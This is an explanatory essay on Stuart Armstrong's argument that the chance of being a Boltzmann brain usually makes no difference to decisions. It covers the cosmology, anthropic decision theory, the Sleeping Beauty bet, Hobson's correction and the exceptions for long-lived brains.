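# Stuart Armstrong on Boltzmann brains: should you act as if you are not one?

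## What is a Boltzmann brain, and why ask how to act instead of what to believe?

A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain, or something equivalent, that forms by random fluctuation and has memories of a past that never happened. Most would last only an instant. Nobody has observed one, but some mainstream models of the universe predict so many that almost every mind with your present thoughts and memories would be a Boltzmann brain. An ordinary observer is an evolved mind whose memories mostly record real events.

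Physicists and philosophers have mostly asked what probability you should assign to being a Boltzmann brain. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks instead whether the chance that you are one should change what you do. His answer is no for most kinds of Boltzmann brain, though there are exceptions.

### Where they would come from

The idea goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained in the late nineteenth century why disorder, or entropy, tends to grow. A gas has vastly more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, so it drifts towards disorder and almost always stays there. A chance fall in entropy of size ΔS has a probability proportional to e^(−ΔS), which is tiny when ΔS is large but never zero. In 1896 Boltzmann suggested that the whole visible world might be one such fluctuation in an infinitely old, otherwise disordered universe.

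Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains what went wrong with that suggestion. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that large fluctuations are exponentially rarer than small ones. If all order came from chance, observers should see only as much order as their existence requires, but we see billions of galaxies more than that. Later physicists extended this reasoning and concluded that the smallest fluctuation containing an observer is a lone brain surrounded by disorder.

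For most of the twentieth century this troubled few cosmologists. A universe that collapsed again would end too soon for brains to form by random fluctuation, and one that expanded forever would thin out until there was nothing left to form them from. Then in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. A universe with such an energy approaches de Sitter space, an empty state that expands forever and is surrounded by a horizon. No signal from beyond the horizon can reach us. Quantum theory gives the horizon a temperature just above absolute zero, about 10⁻³³ electronvolts, so if this state lasts forever, it resembles Boltzmann's eternal gas.

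Carroll quantifies the worry with two toy universes, each the size of the region we can observe. Universe A lasts about 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of ours. Universe B lasts about e^(10¹²²) seconds, long enough for such a system to return close to its starting state. Ordinary observers appear only in the period after the Big Bang, so both universes contain the same number of them. That number is at least 10¹¹, about how many people have lived on Earth, and at most 10¹²⁴, on very generous assumptions about simulated minds.

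Carroll estimates the number of Boltzmann brains from the drop in entropy needed to make one, which is roughly the brain's mass, expressed as energy, divided by the temperature. A minimal brain of 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons has a mass of nearly 10³³ electronvolts. Dividing by the temperature, 10⁻³³ electronvolts, gives an entropy drop of about 10⁶⁶, and so a formation rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶). In universe A the expected number of such brains is effectively zero. In universe B it is e^(10¹²²) multiplied by e^(−10⁶⁶), which is still about e^(10¹²²), because 10⁶⁶ is negligible beside 10¹²². This far exceeds even the generous count of ordinary observers. The result depends on whether brains fluctuate into existence at all and how much time is available for them to do so, and hardly on the exact definition of a brain.

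Having arms and a telescope that picks up radiation left over from the Big Bang doesn't show that you aren't a random fluctuation. In universe B, chance produces far more observers with arms and telescopes than the Big Bang ever did. Checking the telescope again doesn't help, since most observers who remember checking twice are fluctuations too. Evolution is a better way to make brains on a planet that is already far from equilibrium, but starting from equilibrium, a lone brain is enormously more likely to form than a whole biosphere.

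Carroll connects this to full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), Radford Neal's rule that you should update on everything you remember and perceive, but not on claims about which observer you are. In Carroll's version, you treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the observers who share exactly your data. In a universe like B, perhaps one of those observers is ordinary and the rest are fluctuations, so your credence in being a Boltzmann brain, given that universe, should be close to 1.

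### Replies about belief

One response is to deny that Boltzmann brains would form at all. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, argue that empty de Sitter space settles into a quantum state that doesn't change with time. A particle detector placed in it would register heat, but there is no detector there, and in an unchanging state no event occurs that could assemble a brain. The argument assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and an infinite-dimensional space of possible quantum states. The second assumption is weaker, because some approaches to quantum gravity allow only finitely many dimensions, in which case the universe never quite settles and the fluctuations return. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, also starts from the physics, but proposes treating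 the standard cosmological model as an effective theory, one that holds only within a limited domain. We would then have no justification for extrapolating it into the infinite future.

In the 2017 paper, Carroll replies that a cosmology dominated by Boltzmann brains is "cognitively unstable". You would believe in such a universe because of what you know about physics. But if you do live in one, that knowledge very probably fluctuated into your head at random, and you have no reason to trust it. So you can't believe the theory and also believe you have good grounds for it. Carroll recommends giving such cosmologies a prior probability of zero or nearly zero, and admits that this is partly a pragmatic choice, because no observation could show the theory to be false. He applies this to whole cosmologies, and thinks it would be cheating to accept a universe full of Boltzmann brains and stipulate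 that you aren't one of them.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are unstable but holds that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. Elga compares it to swallowing what you thought was aspirin, then reading on the label that the drug makes people hallucinate random labels. You can have a good reason to believe the label, even though believing it seems to destroy your reason for doing so. The experience of reading that label may have been much more likely if you took the drug than if you didn't, and this reason doesn't depend on your eyesight.

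Elga applies the method to cosmology by asking how probable your evidence is on each hypothesis. Suppose you accept that in a large universe you would probably be a Boltzmann brain. Random brains could presumably have a far wider range of experiences than humans do, so an orderly human experience is much more likely in a small universe with no Boltzmann brains. You should then conclude that the universe is small, despite what astronomers say. If you instead reject the indifference principle behind the head-count, you can believe both that the universe is large and that you are an ordinary human. Both positions are stable, and Elga does not choose between them.

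Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, comes closest to advice about action. Müller claims that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, and should act as if you were an ordinary brain. This resembles Armstrong's advice but rests on quite different grounds. Müller proposes a new foundation for physics in which your next experience follows whatever a universal method of induction would predict from your present state. If your past has been orderly, induction predicts that your future will be too. The advice depends on that foundation, which Müller says still needs a satisfactory mathematical form.

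### From credences to decisions

These replies rest on disputed physics, disputed priors or a disputed principle of indifference, and people have to make choices before those disputes are settled. Even settling them might not be enough to determine how to act, because that takes a decision theory (a rule for choosing among acts) as well as a credence. Different decision theories give different answers when other minds are choosing just as you do.

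Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects. Your choice has no effect on what a distant copy of you chooses, so you treat the copy's choice as fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about your copy's choice, since your own choice is evidence of it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related to FDT.

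Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows that two people can assign different probabilities to being a given copy, use different decision theories, and still make the same choices, so you can't infer their probabilities from their behaviour. Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory (ADT), a method for finding the best linked decision in problems about copies of oneself without first assigning a probability to being any particular copy.

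The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, use a drug to erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. Philosophers disagree about what credence she should then give to heads. Some say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and so has learned nothing. Others say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

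Armstrong replaces the question with a bet. At every waking Beauty may buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay? On Sunday, before any of this starts, she can work out the rule she would want her later selves to follow. They can't tell the wakings apart, so on tails they will either buy twice or refuse twice. If the price is £*x*, her reckoning depends on how she adds up the results:

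| | She counts total winnings | She counts average winnings per waking |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, one waking | −*x* | −*x* |
| Tails, two wakings | 2(1 − *x*) | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value, at even odds | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 1/2 − *x* |
| Highest price worth paying | £2/3 | £1/2 |

You would expect a price of £2/3 from someone whose credence in tails is 2/3, and £1/2 from someone whose credence is 1/2. But the coin has a probability of 1/2 in both columns. The difference, which people would usually explain by probabilities, comes entirely from what Beauty cares about. If she averages over ten other people as well as her own wakings, the price she will pay rises to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of other people grows.

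Linking decisions is easy when the agents are identical copies, and ADT extends it to agents who differ. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if it becomes true when both believe it. For identical copies, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not, because both would act on that belief in the same way and so decide alike. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to each possible world. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, and recommends it for the gains it allows, without claiming that it is the ideal decision theory. A causal decision theorist can still object that Beauty's Monday choice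 does not cause her Tuesday one.

ADT is well suited to Boltzmann brains. An eternal universe might contain infinitely many of them, and the usual rules for the probability of being a given observer break down with infinite numbers. ADT still gives answers if utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options. It also focuses on what happens after the choice. If the coin lands tails, each of Beauty's two wakings leads to a ticket that pays out, but a brain that dissolves mid-thought never receives a payout. Armstrong's irrelevance argument starts from this point. He argues that, when making a choice, you can ignore any possibility in which the choice changes nothing you value.

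### Which of Armstrong's texts says what

Armstrong gives his views on the subject in a paper and three posts on LessWrong, a discussion site, and his advice is not the same in all the posts.

- The 2017 paper is the source for ADT and for the Sleeping Beauty bet.
- *Anthropics made easy?* contains the flat advice: Boltzmann brains may cause trouble for probability theory, but in making decisions you should ignore them.
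- *Are you in a Boltzmann simulation?* deals with the physics. Armstrong separates brains that arise as brief quantum fluctuations from objects that de Sitter space produces and that endure. Among the latter are Boltzmann simulations, computers formed by random fluctuation that run minds for a long time, so that those minds' choices affect their later experience. Armstrong first argued that most observer-moments (brief stretches of one mind's experience) of the enduring kind would occur inside such simulations, then withdrew the claim after a reader, Donald Hobson, found a mistake in the reasoning.
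- *Boltzmann brain decision theory* is the central text. In it Armstrong works out when the flat advice fails, which happens when a Boltzmann brain lives long enough for its choice to affect its own happiness. The calculations use formulas for CDT and FDT. Armstrong doesn't invoke ADT by name there, although the FDT formula also links the decisions of separate minds.

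## Why might the chance of being a Boltzmann brain make no difference to a choice?

The irrelevance argument needs only an ordinary expected-value calculation. Let p be your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain. An act A is worth b(A) to you if you are one and v(A) if you are an ordinary observer, so its expected value is

p × b(A) + (1 − p) × v(A)

Suppose that a Boltzmann brain dissolves before its choice can change anything it values. Then b is the same for every act, and it cancels when you compare two of them:

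value of A − value of B = (1 − p) × (v(A) − v(B))

As long as p, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain, is below 1, the factor (1 − p) is positive. Multiplying by it can shrink the difference in expected value between A and B but can't reverse it, so A beats B exactly when it would for an ordinary observer.

Say you can either post a job application or throw it away. For an ordinary observer, posting it is worth 100 and throwing it away is worth 40. A Boltzmann brain gets 5 either way, for its half-second of experience.

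| Credence p | Post it | Throw it away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 0.999999 | 5.000095 | 5.000035 | 0.00006 |

You should post the job application in both cases. A higher credence that you are a Boltzmann brain doesn't make the stamp a worse buy, because it reduces the expected cost of the stamp and the expected benefit of the job by the same factor.

At p = 1 the difference is zero, so you would have no reason to post the letter or to do anything else instead. But on Carroll's count of observers, your credence stays below 1, though only by about e^(−10¹²²), because even in his universe B a few observers are ordinary.

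The cancellation assumes that p and b are each the same for every act. If posting the letter were evidence that you are a Boltzmann brain, p would differ between acts and b would no longer drop out. If b differs between acts, then the higher your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain, the smaller the difference needed to change which act is better. At p = 0.999999, throwing the letter away becomes the better act if it gives a Boltzmann brain even 0.0001 more than posting it does.

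Acting as if you are not a Boltzmann brain is different from believing that you are not one. Someone with a credence of 0.999999 that they are a Boltzmann brain still posts the letter. You couldn't discover their belief by offering them a bet. Suppose a ticket costs 99p and pays £1 if the buyer is an ordinary observer. They should buy it, because a Boltzmann brain won't exist long enough for the loss of 99p to matter, and someone who is sure of being ordinary should buy it too.

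### How Armstrong puts it

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong (2018) reaches the argument through a puzzle about evidence. He proposes that you start with a prior and update it on the fact that a being like you exists. But any large universe with random fluctuations almost certainly contains you as a Boltzmann brain, so you learn almost nothing about such a universe from your existence, not even that it is hospitable to life.

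Armstrong assumes that our memories are roughly accurate, that the Earth exists much as we know it, and that the laws of physics we know hold across the observable universe. His reason is practical. Your actions have no consequences if you vanish in the next microsecond and can do nothing about it, so whenever you make a decision, you should assume that you will survive. He therefore says of Boltzmann brains that "we should ignore them from a decision theory standpoint".

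Armstrong says the chance that induction breaks down tomorrow also makes no difference to a choice, for a slightly different reason. Your actions would still have consequences, but you have no idea what they would be. If you can't tell which act would turn out better, every act has the same expected value in that case, so the case doesn't change how the acts compare.

Armstrong later marked most of the post as obsolete, including the passage on Boltzmann brains. A commenter had pointed out that, under his updating rule, a single Boltzmann brain with your experiences would stop you from learning anything, even if you know that nearly everyone with those experiences is ordinary. Armstrong agreed and said he had concluded that no theory of anthropic probability works when there are duplicates of you.

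Armstrong gave up the updating rule but kept the argument about decisions. In a comment under his later post on Boltzmann simulations, he wrote that there is no point computing the probability of being a Boltzmann brain when your decision is irrelevant, but that long-lived Boltzmann simulations should be included because causality matters there. This view is narrower than the unqualified advice to act as if you are not a Boltzmann brain.

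### Forerunners on LessWrong

A user called PlatypusNinja had made the argument several years earlier in *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* (2010), a reply to *Forcing Anthropics* (2009), a post by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. PlatypusNinja's rule is that you can safely ignore any possible state of the universe in which your actions don't affect your utility.

In the example, you are on a runaway train heading for a cliff, with one button marked "eject" and another marked "self-destruct painfully". An infallible being tells you there is a 50% chance that both buttons are fake and you will die whatever you do. You should still press "eject", and the same is true if the chance is 99% or if nobody can estimate it. At 99% you might be "pretty sad about this", which is a sign that you still believe the bad news.

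PlatypusNinja calls Boltzmann brains, brains in jars and people in computer simulations the same possibility, and applies the rule to all of them. That goes too far, because the choice matters to a simulated person, who gets hurt if they put a hand on a simulated stove. Armstrong avoids this mistake by treating Boltzmann simulations separately.

A commenter answering *A boltzmann brain question* made the stronger claim that any statement implying that none of your actions matter can be "safely marked false", because if the statement is true, acting as if it were false does no harm. The commenter therefore didn't bother to estimate the probability of being a Boltzmann brain. Another reader objected that such a brain could at least spend its last fraction of a second on pleasant thoughts. The person who asked the question accepted the point about decisions but still wanted to know what followed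 for philosophy.

A commenter on *Forcing Anthropics* argued that an agent has to assume an objective, causal reality before it can use decision theory. The commenter reasoned that a Boltzmann brain can't trust its memories, which is close to Carroll's point about cognitive instability, and that it would be futile for such a brain to try to get good outcomes.

Another LessWrong commenter made a version of the argument about accuracy. Even if most minds in your present state are Boltzmann brains, the commenter argued, you will do better in the long run by committing to the belief that you aren't one. If you are one, the commitment ends when you disintegrate, and if you aren't, it will serve you well for decades. The commenter conceded that the belief might well be false when you adopt it.

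### Does this avoid the question of what to expect?

Yudkowsky complained that the accounts of anthropic reasoning he knew seemed to imply that he should expect his experience to dissolve into chaos in the next instant. One LessWrong user replied that expecting something is a mental act and, like any other act, should be judged by its usefulness as well as by the event's probability. On this view, expecting to dissolve is useless, so you shouldn't do it even if you almost certainly will dissolve.

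A critic answered that this only avoids the problem by redefining "expect". People who ask whether they should expect something, the critic said, want to know whether they would be correct to expect it. The first user accepted that they might be correct, but asked why that mattered if the same things needed doing with the same urgency. The critic was willing to call the question unimportant in practice but did not think this solved it.

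The critic is right that the cancellation gives you no information about p, even though it lets you choose without knowing p. Someone who wants to know what is about to happen to them, and not just what to do, still has to go back to the disputes about belief.

In *Anthropics and Fermi* (2018), Armstrong tried to say what we should expect to see when we look for alien civilisations. People kept asking him this, and he felt that calling the question incoherent didn't quite answer it. He treats your best estimate as the one that gets the best score under a proper scoring rule, a rule under which you do best on average by stating your honest probability. He then adds up or averages the scores of different observers. Boltzmann brains don't count, because the estimate concerns the galaxy an observer lives in, and they don't live in the galaxy they believe they live in.

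A commenter noted that some Boltzmann brains must suspect what they are, so not all of their beliefs are wrong. Another suggested deciding to treat a coin as biased 99 to 1 and betting that way for a day. You would lose money because your decision wouldn't change how the coin lands, so what you observe can't simply be a matter of how you make decisions. Armstrong replied that a bad prior ruins both probability and decision theory, and that the expectation of an event isn't well defined when there are duplicates. His scoring rule gives a reason to leave Boltzmann brains out of an estimate about aliens, but not a way to know whether you are about to dissolve.

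### Which Boltzmann brains meet the condition?

Whether the chance of being a Boltzmann brain matters to a decision depends on whether b is the same for every act. In his post on decision theory for Boltzmann brains, Armstrong gives two tests for whether a brain's choice can matter. The brain has to last long enough, which he takes to mean a second or more, and its choice has to cause its later experience. If you decide to be happy but immediately feel pain for no reason, the decision was pointless. A brain that fails the first test has no later experience to affect, and one that fails the second may have later experience, but the choice doesn't affect it. Either way, every act is equally good in expectation.

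One reader of Armstrong's post on Boltzmann simulations imagined a piece of brain that appears with all its particles moving in reverse, so that its thoughts run backwards in time. Armstrong answered that a brain is irrelevant if its causality doesn't work in a way we can understand, but that some backward-running brains would follow an understandable causality from the inside, and those count. Another reader asked about the atoms in a table, whose random collisions might occasionally have the same causal structure as a moment of experience. Armstrong dismissed such minds as crazy, because their beliefs correspond to nothing and any causality in them is coincidence.

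He then asks which of the Boltzmann brains that physics might produce would pass. For a quantum fluctuation of mass M kilograms that lasts t seconds, he gives a probability of about

e^(−tM × 10⁵¹)

The probability of a one-kilogram brain that lasts a tenth of a second, which Armstrong takes to be long enough for a single coherent thought, is about e^(−10⁵⁰). The volume of space you consider hardly matters. The visible universe over its whole history is about 10²⁴⁴ times larger than the smallest region physicists normally consider, and that changes the exponent by only about 560. It also hardly matters whether you ask for any brain or for one with exactly your memories. A one-kilogram object the size of a head has at most about e^(10⁴²) possible states, so specifying one of them changes the exponent by at most about 10⁴², which is negligible beside 10⁵⁰.

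Nearly all Boltzmann brains fail the duration test, since each further second makes a one-kilogram brain less likely by a factor of e^(10⁵¹). Armstrong thinks the rare long-lived ones fail the causality test. Because the exponent is proportional to duration, one brain lasting two seconds is exactly as probable as two unconnected brains lasting one second each. He infers that a long-lived fluctuation is a string of separate moments that happen to follow one another. He adds that he may have misunderstood the physics papers, and in the later post he is less sure about causality than about the short lifetimes.

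The inference is weak. A radioactive atom is as likely to survive two hours as two separate atoms are to survive one hour each, yet the atom in the second hour is the same atom and is there because it was there in the first. This matters because an hour-long quantum brain, with a probability of about e^(−3.6 × 10⁵⁴), is still far more likely than anything of the same mass in Armstrong's second category.

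Objects in that category, the enduring ones that de Sitter space produces or "nucleates", have a probability of about

e^(−M × 10⁶⁹)

This agrees with Carroll's estimate of e^(−10⁶⁶), since the minimal brain in his calculation weighs about a gram. All these figures apply only if the fluctuations happen, which *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* disputes. One reader observed that our uncertainty about the physical model is surely much larger than the probabilities calculated within it.

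The formula for the probability of a nucleated object doesn't include time, so only mass makes the object less likely. Armstrong assumed that a bare brain in empty space would work for one second. The probability of N such brains is e^(−N × 10⁶⁹). The probability of a single brain that lasts N seconds is e^(−M_N × 10⁶⁹), where M_N is the mass in kilograms needed to keep it working that long. M_N can be much smaller than N. For example, the longest moonwalk, on Apollo 17, lasted 27,416 seconds, and the astronaut and spacesuit together weighed less than 200 kilograms. Half a gram of matter and half a gram of antimatter would release enough energy to run a brain for 140,000 years, although the equipment would add mass. A small, tough computer would do even better, and could run many minds with little extra mass. Armstrong concluded that most observer-moments of nucleated brains would occur inside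 Boltzmann simulations, which pass both tests.

### Hobson's correction

Armstrong's mistake, which Hobson found, was to compare the chance of one long-lived brain with the chance of many short-lived brains in the same small region. That comparison is right if you already know that the region contains a lot of experience, but it doesn't tell you where most experience occurs.

Hobson's analogy is a lottery with a billion players, one prize of £1,000,000 and a thousand prizes of £100,000. If you learn that your friends have won at least £1,000,000 between them, one of them probably won the top prize. With a thousand friends, the chance of that was one in a million, while the chance that ten of them won smaller prizes was about 10⁻³⁷. But if you pick a random pound of the prize money, it probably went to someone who won a smaller prize, because the smaller prizes add up to £100 million.

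Most observer-moments belong to short-lived brains, because long-lived ones are too rare for their extra moments to make up the difference. In a region of space and time about e^(10⁶⁹) in size, you would expect to find one bare one-kilogram brain. The chance that the region also contains a brain with a kilogram of life support, two kilograms in all, is about e^(−10⁶⁹). To make up for that rarity, the life support would have to keep the brain alive for e^(10⁶⁹) seconds, and nothing could do that.

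One commenter defended the original claim by pointing out that a one-gram supercomputer might run trillions of observer-moments a second and would weigh a thousand times less than a brain. Another replied that you could redo the analysis with the smallest device able to simulate a brain for a few seconds. Adding mass to make that device last longer makes it rarer by a much larger factor than it extends its lifetime.

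Armstrong worked through the numbers, agreed and corrected the post, but his post on decision theory for Boltzmann brains still has the original claim. That post's two tests and its formulas don't depend on the claim. The correction seems to help the irrelevance argument, because it means the typical nucleated brain lasts about a second at best and has almost no time to benefit from a choice.

If short-lived Boltzmann brains cancel, only the number of long-lived ones relative to ordinary observers matters, and Hobson's correction doesn't affect that ratio. In Carroll's universe B, the expected number of 200-kilogram Boltzmann astronauts is e^(10¹²²) multiplied by e^(−2 × 10⁷¹), which is still about e^(10¹²²), while there are at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. Someone who believes in universe B and sets their credence by counting observers can't use the irrelevance argument to dismiss Boltzmann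 brains altogether, because nearly all the observers left after the short-lived ones cancel are Boltzmann brains whose choices can matter to them.

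## What if a Boltzmann brain lives long enough to enjoy something?

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong flatly advised ignoring Boltzmann brains. In the comments, a reader called Charlie imagined choosing between an hour of lifting weights, which brings benefits later, and an hour of eating chocolate, which is enjoyable right away. If you think you will survive the hour but very probably dissolve straight after it, why not eat the chocolate?

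The irrelevance argument fails for a Boltzmann brain that lives long enough to taste the chocolate. The argument depends on the brain getting the same value from every act, but this brain gets more from one act than from the other.

### Armstrong's formula

*Boltzmann brain decision theory* contains a formula for such cases. Under CDT, the only Boltzmann brains that count are exact copies of you, because those are the ones you might be. Armstrong splits your preferences into happiness and everything else you want, and gives the expected utility of an action a as

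P_B(U_B(a) + H_B(a)) + (1 − P_B)(U(a) + H(a))

P_B is the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain at this moment. U(a) is the expected extent to which the world goes as you want if the ordinary you takes action a, and H(a) is your expected happiness in that case. U_B(a) and H_B(a) are the same quantities if a Boltzmann copy of you takes the action.

Suppose one of the things you want is the end of malaria. A brain that spends ten seconds in empty space does nothing about malaria whichever act it chooses, so U_B(a) is the same for every act and Armstrong drops it. H_B(a) has to stay, because the brain's happiness depends on what goes on inside it, and a choice can affect that within ten seconds. For brains that last about ten seconds or less, the formula becomes

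P_B·H_B(a) + (1 − P_B)(U(a) + H(a))

Now suppose that eating chocolate immediately gives either kind of mind 1 unit of pleasure, while lifting weights gives 10 units later, and only to an ordinary observer. Chocolate is then worth 1 whatever P_B is, and lifting weights is worth 10(1 − P_B).

| P_B | Chocolate | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 |

Lifting the weights is the better choice if P_B is below 0.9, and eating the chocolate is better if it is above. If lifting is unpleasant, so that either kind of mind immediately loses 1 unit, the threshold falls to 0.8. A larger later benefit raises the threshold. If lifting caused no immediate loss and gave 1,000 units later, it would be the better choice at any P_B below 0.999.

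So you should choose as an ordinary observer would, regardless of your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain, only if H_B is the same for every act. H_B is the same for every act if the brain lasts a microsecond, because such a brain can't taste anything or feel any strain.

An hour of eating chocolate is longer than the formula assumes, since Armstrong simplified it for brains that last ten seconds or less. A ten-second brain would have time for about one bite, and a bare brain couldn't eat it. To enjoy the whole hour, it would need a body or a machine that supplies the taste, which makes it more like a Boltzmann simulation. In ten seconds, the realistic choice is between a pleasant thought and a useful but tedious one.

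In *Momentism*, Arel (2025) recommends the pleasant thought to anyone who is a Boltzmann brain. Such a brain has a tiny chance of influencing its next moment of experience, and the chance falls exponentially with each moment after that, so it should aim only to enjoy the next one. Arel doesn't say how likely you are to be a Boltzmann brain, which you also need to know before you can take the advice.

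### Ten to the forty lives

Another commenter agreed with Charlie and went further, arguing that under FNC you become extremely confident that you are a Boltzmann brain and then discount distant times and places very steeply. A benefit that arrives in fifty years, or on the other side of the planet, is real only for minds in an ordered region large enough to contain it. Small ordered regions are far more common than large ones, so you would end up living for the moment and caring only about yourself.

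The commenter thought you would do this even in front of a button that would save 10⁴⁰ happy lives by letting humanity colonise all the space it could reach. A real button like that needs order across all of that space, while the experience of standing in front of one needs only a pod that holds a person and runs a simulation.

In Carroll's universe B, which lasts long enough for Boltzmann brains to vastly outnumber everyone else, your credence in being ordinary is about e^(−10¹²²). Since 10⁴⁰ is only about e⁹², the expected number of lives saved is about e^(92 − 10¹²²), so close to zero that a second of lost pleasure would outweigh it. If you give up nothing by pressing the button, you should still press it, because a person in a pod is no worse off for having done so. But doing good usually means giving something up.

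One commenter in the thread claimed that in a universe at maximum entropy, you are more likely to be a Boltzmann brain that survives for an hour than to be on Earth. Another objected that a brain needs an hour of coincidences to survive that long, whereas a single coincidence could produce a habitable environment that lasts for hours. The response was that "Boltzmann brain" here meant anyone with your memories who formed by fluctuation, and that the most likely way for such a person to last an hour was with an accidental simulation device and an hour of tolerable surroundings.

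The reply is right that one coincidence is more likely than an hour of them, but a small pod is a much more likely habitable environment than a planet. Armstrong's formula for objects that de Sitter space produces gives a one-tonne pod a probability of about e^(−10⁷²) and an object with the mass of the Earth about e^(−6 × 10⁹³).

Some people doubt that small fluctuations contain most of the observers. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* (2026) asked whether observers in solar systems that fluctuate into existence might outnumber lone brains. A brain is an intricate arrangement of matter, while a young solar system is mostly hydrogen in one place, and quadrillions of observers could evolve there over billions of years. *Do most Boltzmann brains live in Boltzmann solar systems* considers the same question and presents its answer as speculation.

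On Armstrong's figures, the Sun's mass alone gives a probability of about e^(−2 × 10⁹⁹) of arising by fluctuation. A quadrillion observers, each with a million times as much experience as a lone brain, would offset that by a factor of only about e⁴⁸. The intricacy of a brain also makes far too little difference to offset it.

You might escape by rejecting FNC, and Armstrong gives a reason to do so in *Anthropics*, a post showing that the rule can change your credence in a way you could have predicted. Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or 99, with equal probability, and each copy is about to watch its own long series of coin tosses. Before the tosses, every copy has the same memories, so FNC gives each possibility 1/2. Afterwards, FNC gives the universe with 99 copies about 0.99, because the series you saw is about 99 times as likely to occur somewhere in that universe as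 in the universe with one copy. But you knew before the tosses that any series would have this effect.

This is a good objection to using FNC to compare universes, but it doesn't help someone who already believes in universe B. Their near-certainty comes from a head-count within that universe, which doesn't require using FNC to compare universes.

### Choosing for every version of yourself

One commenter replied to Charlie by suggesting that you choose a policy for all your versions at once. If you eat the chocolate, your ordinary versions will eat it too, and the commenter cared much more about them than about the Boltzmann ones. The commenter wasn't sure how to make the mathematics work with infinitely many versions.

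Suppose there are finitely many versions of you, with N Boltzmann versions for each ordinary one, and you care k times as much about a Boltzmann version as an ordinary one. A policy of eating chocolate is worth 1 + kN and one of lifting weights is worth 10, so lifting is the better policy if kN is below 9.

If you care equally about your Boltzmann and ordinary versions, k is 1, and you should lift only when there are fewer than nine Boltzmann versions for each ordinary one, which is the same threshold as P_B = 0.9. Choosing a policy therefore changes nothing by itself, and the reply depends entirely on k. For lifting to be the right choice in universe B, k would have to be below about e^(−10¹²²), a far smaller weight than most people have in mind when they say they care less about something.

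A reader of Yudkowsky's post described a preference that could be this extreme, which is to care more about observer-moments in mathematically simple universes, in places that are simple to describe. The reader credits the idea to the LessWrong writer Scott Garrabrant. On this view, expecting not to dissolve just means carrying on making dinner, which helps the versions of you in simple places, instead of meditating on death, which helps the versions that are about to die.

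Suppose your concern for a mind halves with each extra bit of information needed to say where and when it exists. Specifying a place and time in the visible universe's history so far takes about 800 bits, so your concern for an ordinary observer is about e^(−560). Specifying one in the immense future of universe B takes far more bits, so your concern for a brain there is about e^(−10¹²²). There are about e^(10¹²²) × e^(−10⁶⁶) such brains, so your concern for all of them together is about e^(−10⁶⁶). That is negligible compared with e^(−560), so you should lift the weights.

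Yudkowsky asked whether someone who cared a lot about universes in which they win the lottery should expect to win it. He said they shouldn't, because preferences don't control what we see, so the orderly world we see still needs an explanation. The reader replied that the explanation wouldn't matter to any decision. A person who thought life had meaning only if they won would already have planned only for winning, and would have no reason to investigate why they had won. The reader added that believing life had meaning only if you won would be very silly.

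The reader's preference is a consistent way of choosing between chocolate and weights. But it means caring less about someone's pleasure because of where they are, and a person who doesn't already feel that way has no reason here to start.

### "Still here"

Another reply to Charlie was that if you believe you are a Boltzmann brain, you expect to be gone in a microsecond and shouldn't be asking what to do next. Lasting any longer is extremely strong evidence that you aren't one, so if you can decide how to spend an hour, you should lift weights.

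The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this kind of argument the "Still Here" response and argues against it in *Against Still Here Reply to Boltzmann* (2015). He quotes two physicists who had made it. In 2008, J. Richard Gott counted to ten, found that he was still there and concluded that he wasn't a Boltzmann brain. In 2014, Max Tegmark told his readers to examine their memories. He reasoned that there are far more ways to get a set of memories almost right than exactly right, so a Boltzmann brain should soon find absurdities, such as a memory of Beethoven's Fifth sounding like static.

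Schwitzgebel points out that after you count to ten, you can always ask whether you came into existence just now with a false memory of counting. A brain could also form with the false impression that it had just checked its memories and found them coherent. Both tests rely on memory of the past several seconds, and that memory may be false.

He also objects that the test leaves out the starting odds. Suppose there are 10^(10¹⁰⁰) Boltzmann brains for each ordinary observer, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of those brains stays coherent for ten seconds. After you last ten seconds, the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain are still 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 100) to 1.

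The test would work with less extreme starting odds, provided you could trust your memory of it. If there were a million Boltzmann brains for each ordinary observer and the same tiny fraction lasted ten seconds, surviving that long would make the odds 10⁹⁴ to 1 that you were ordinary. But in universe B, even people in one-tonne pods vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so surviving for an hour would barely change P_B.

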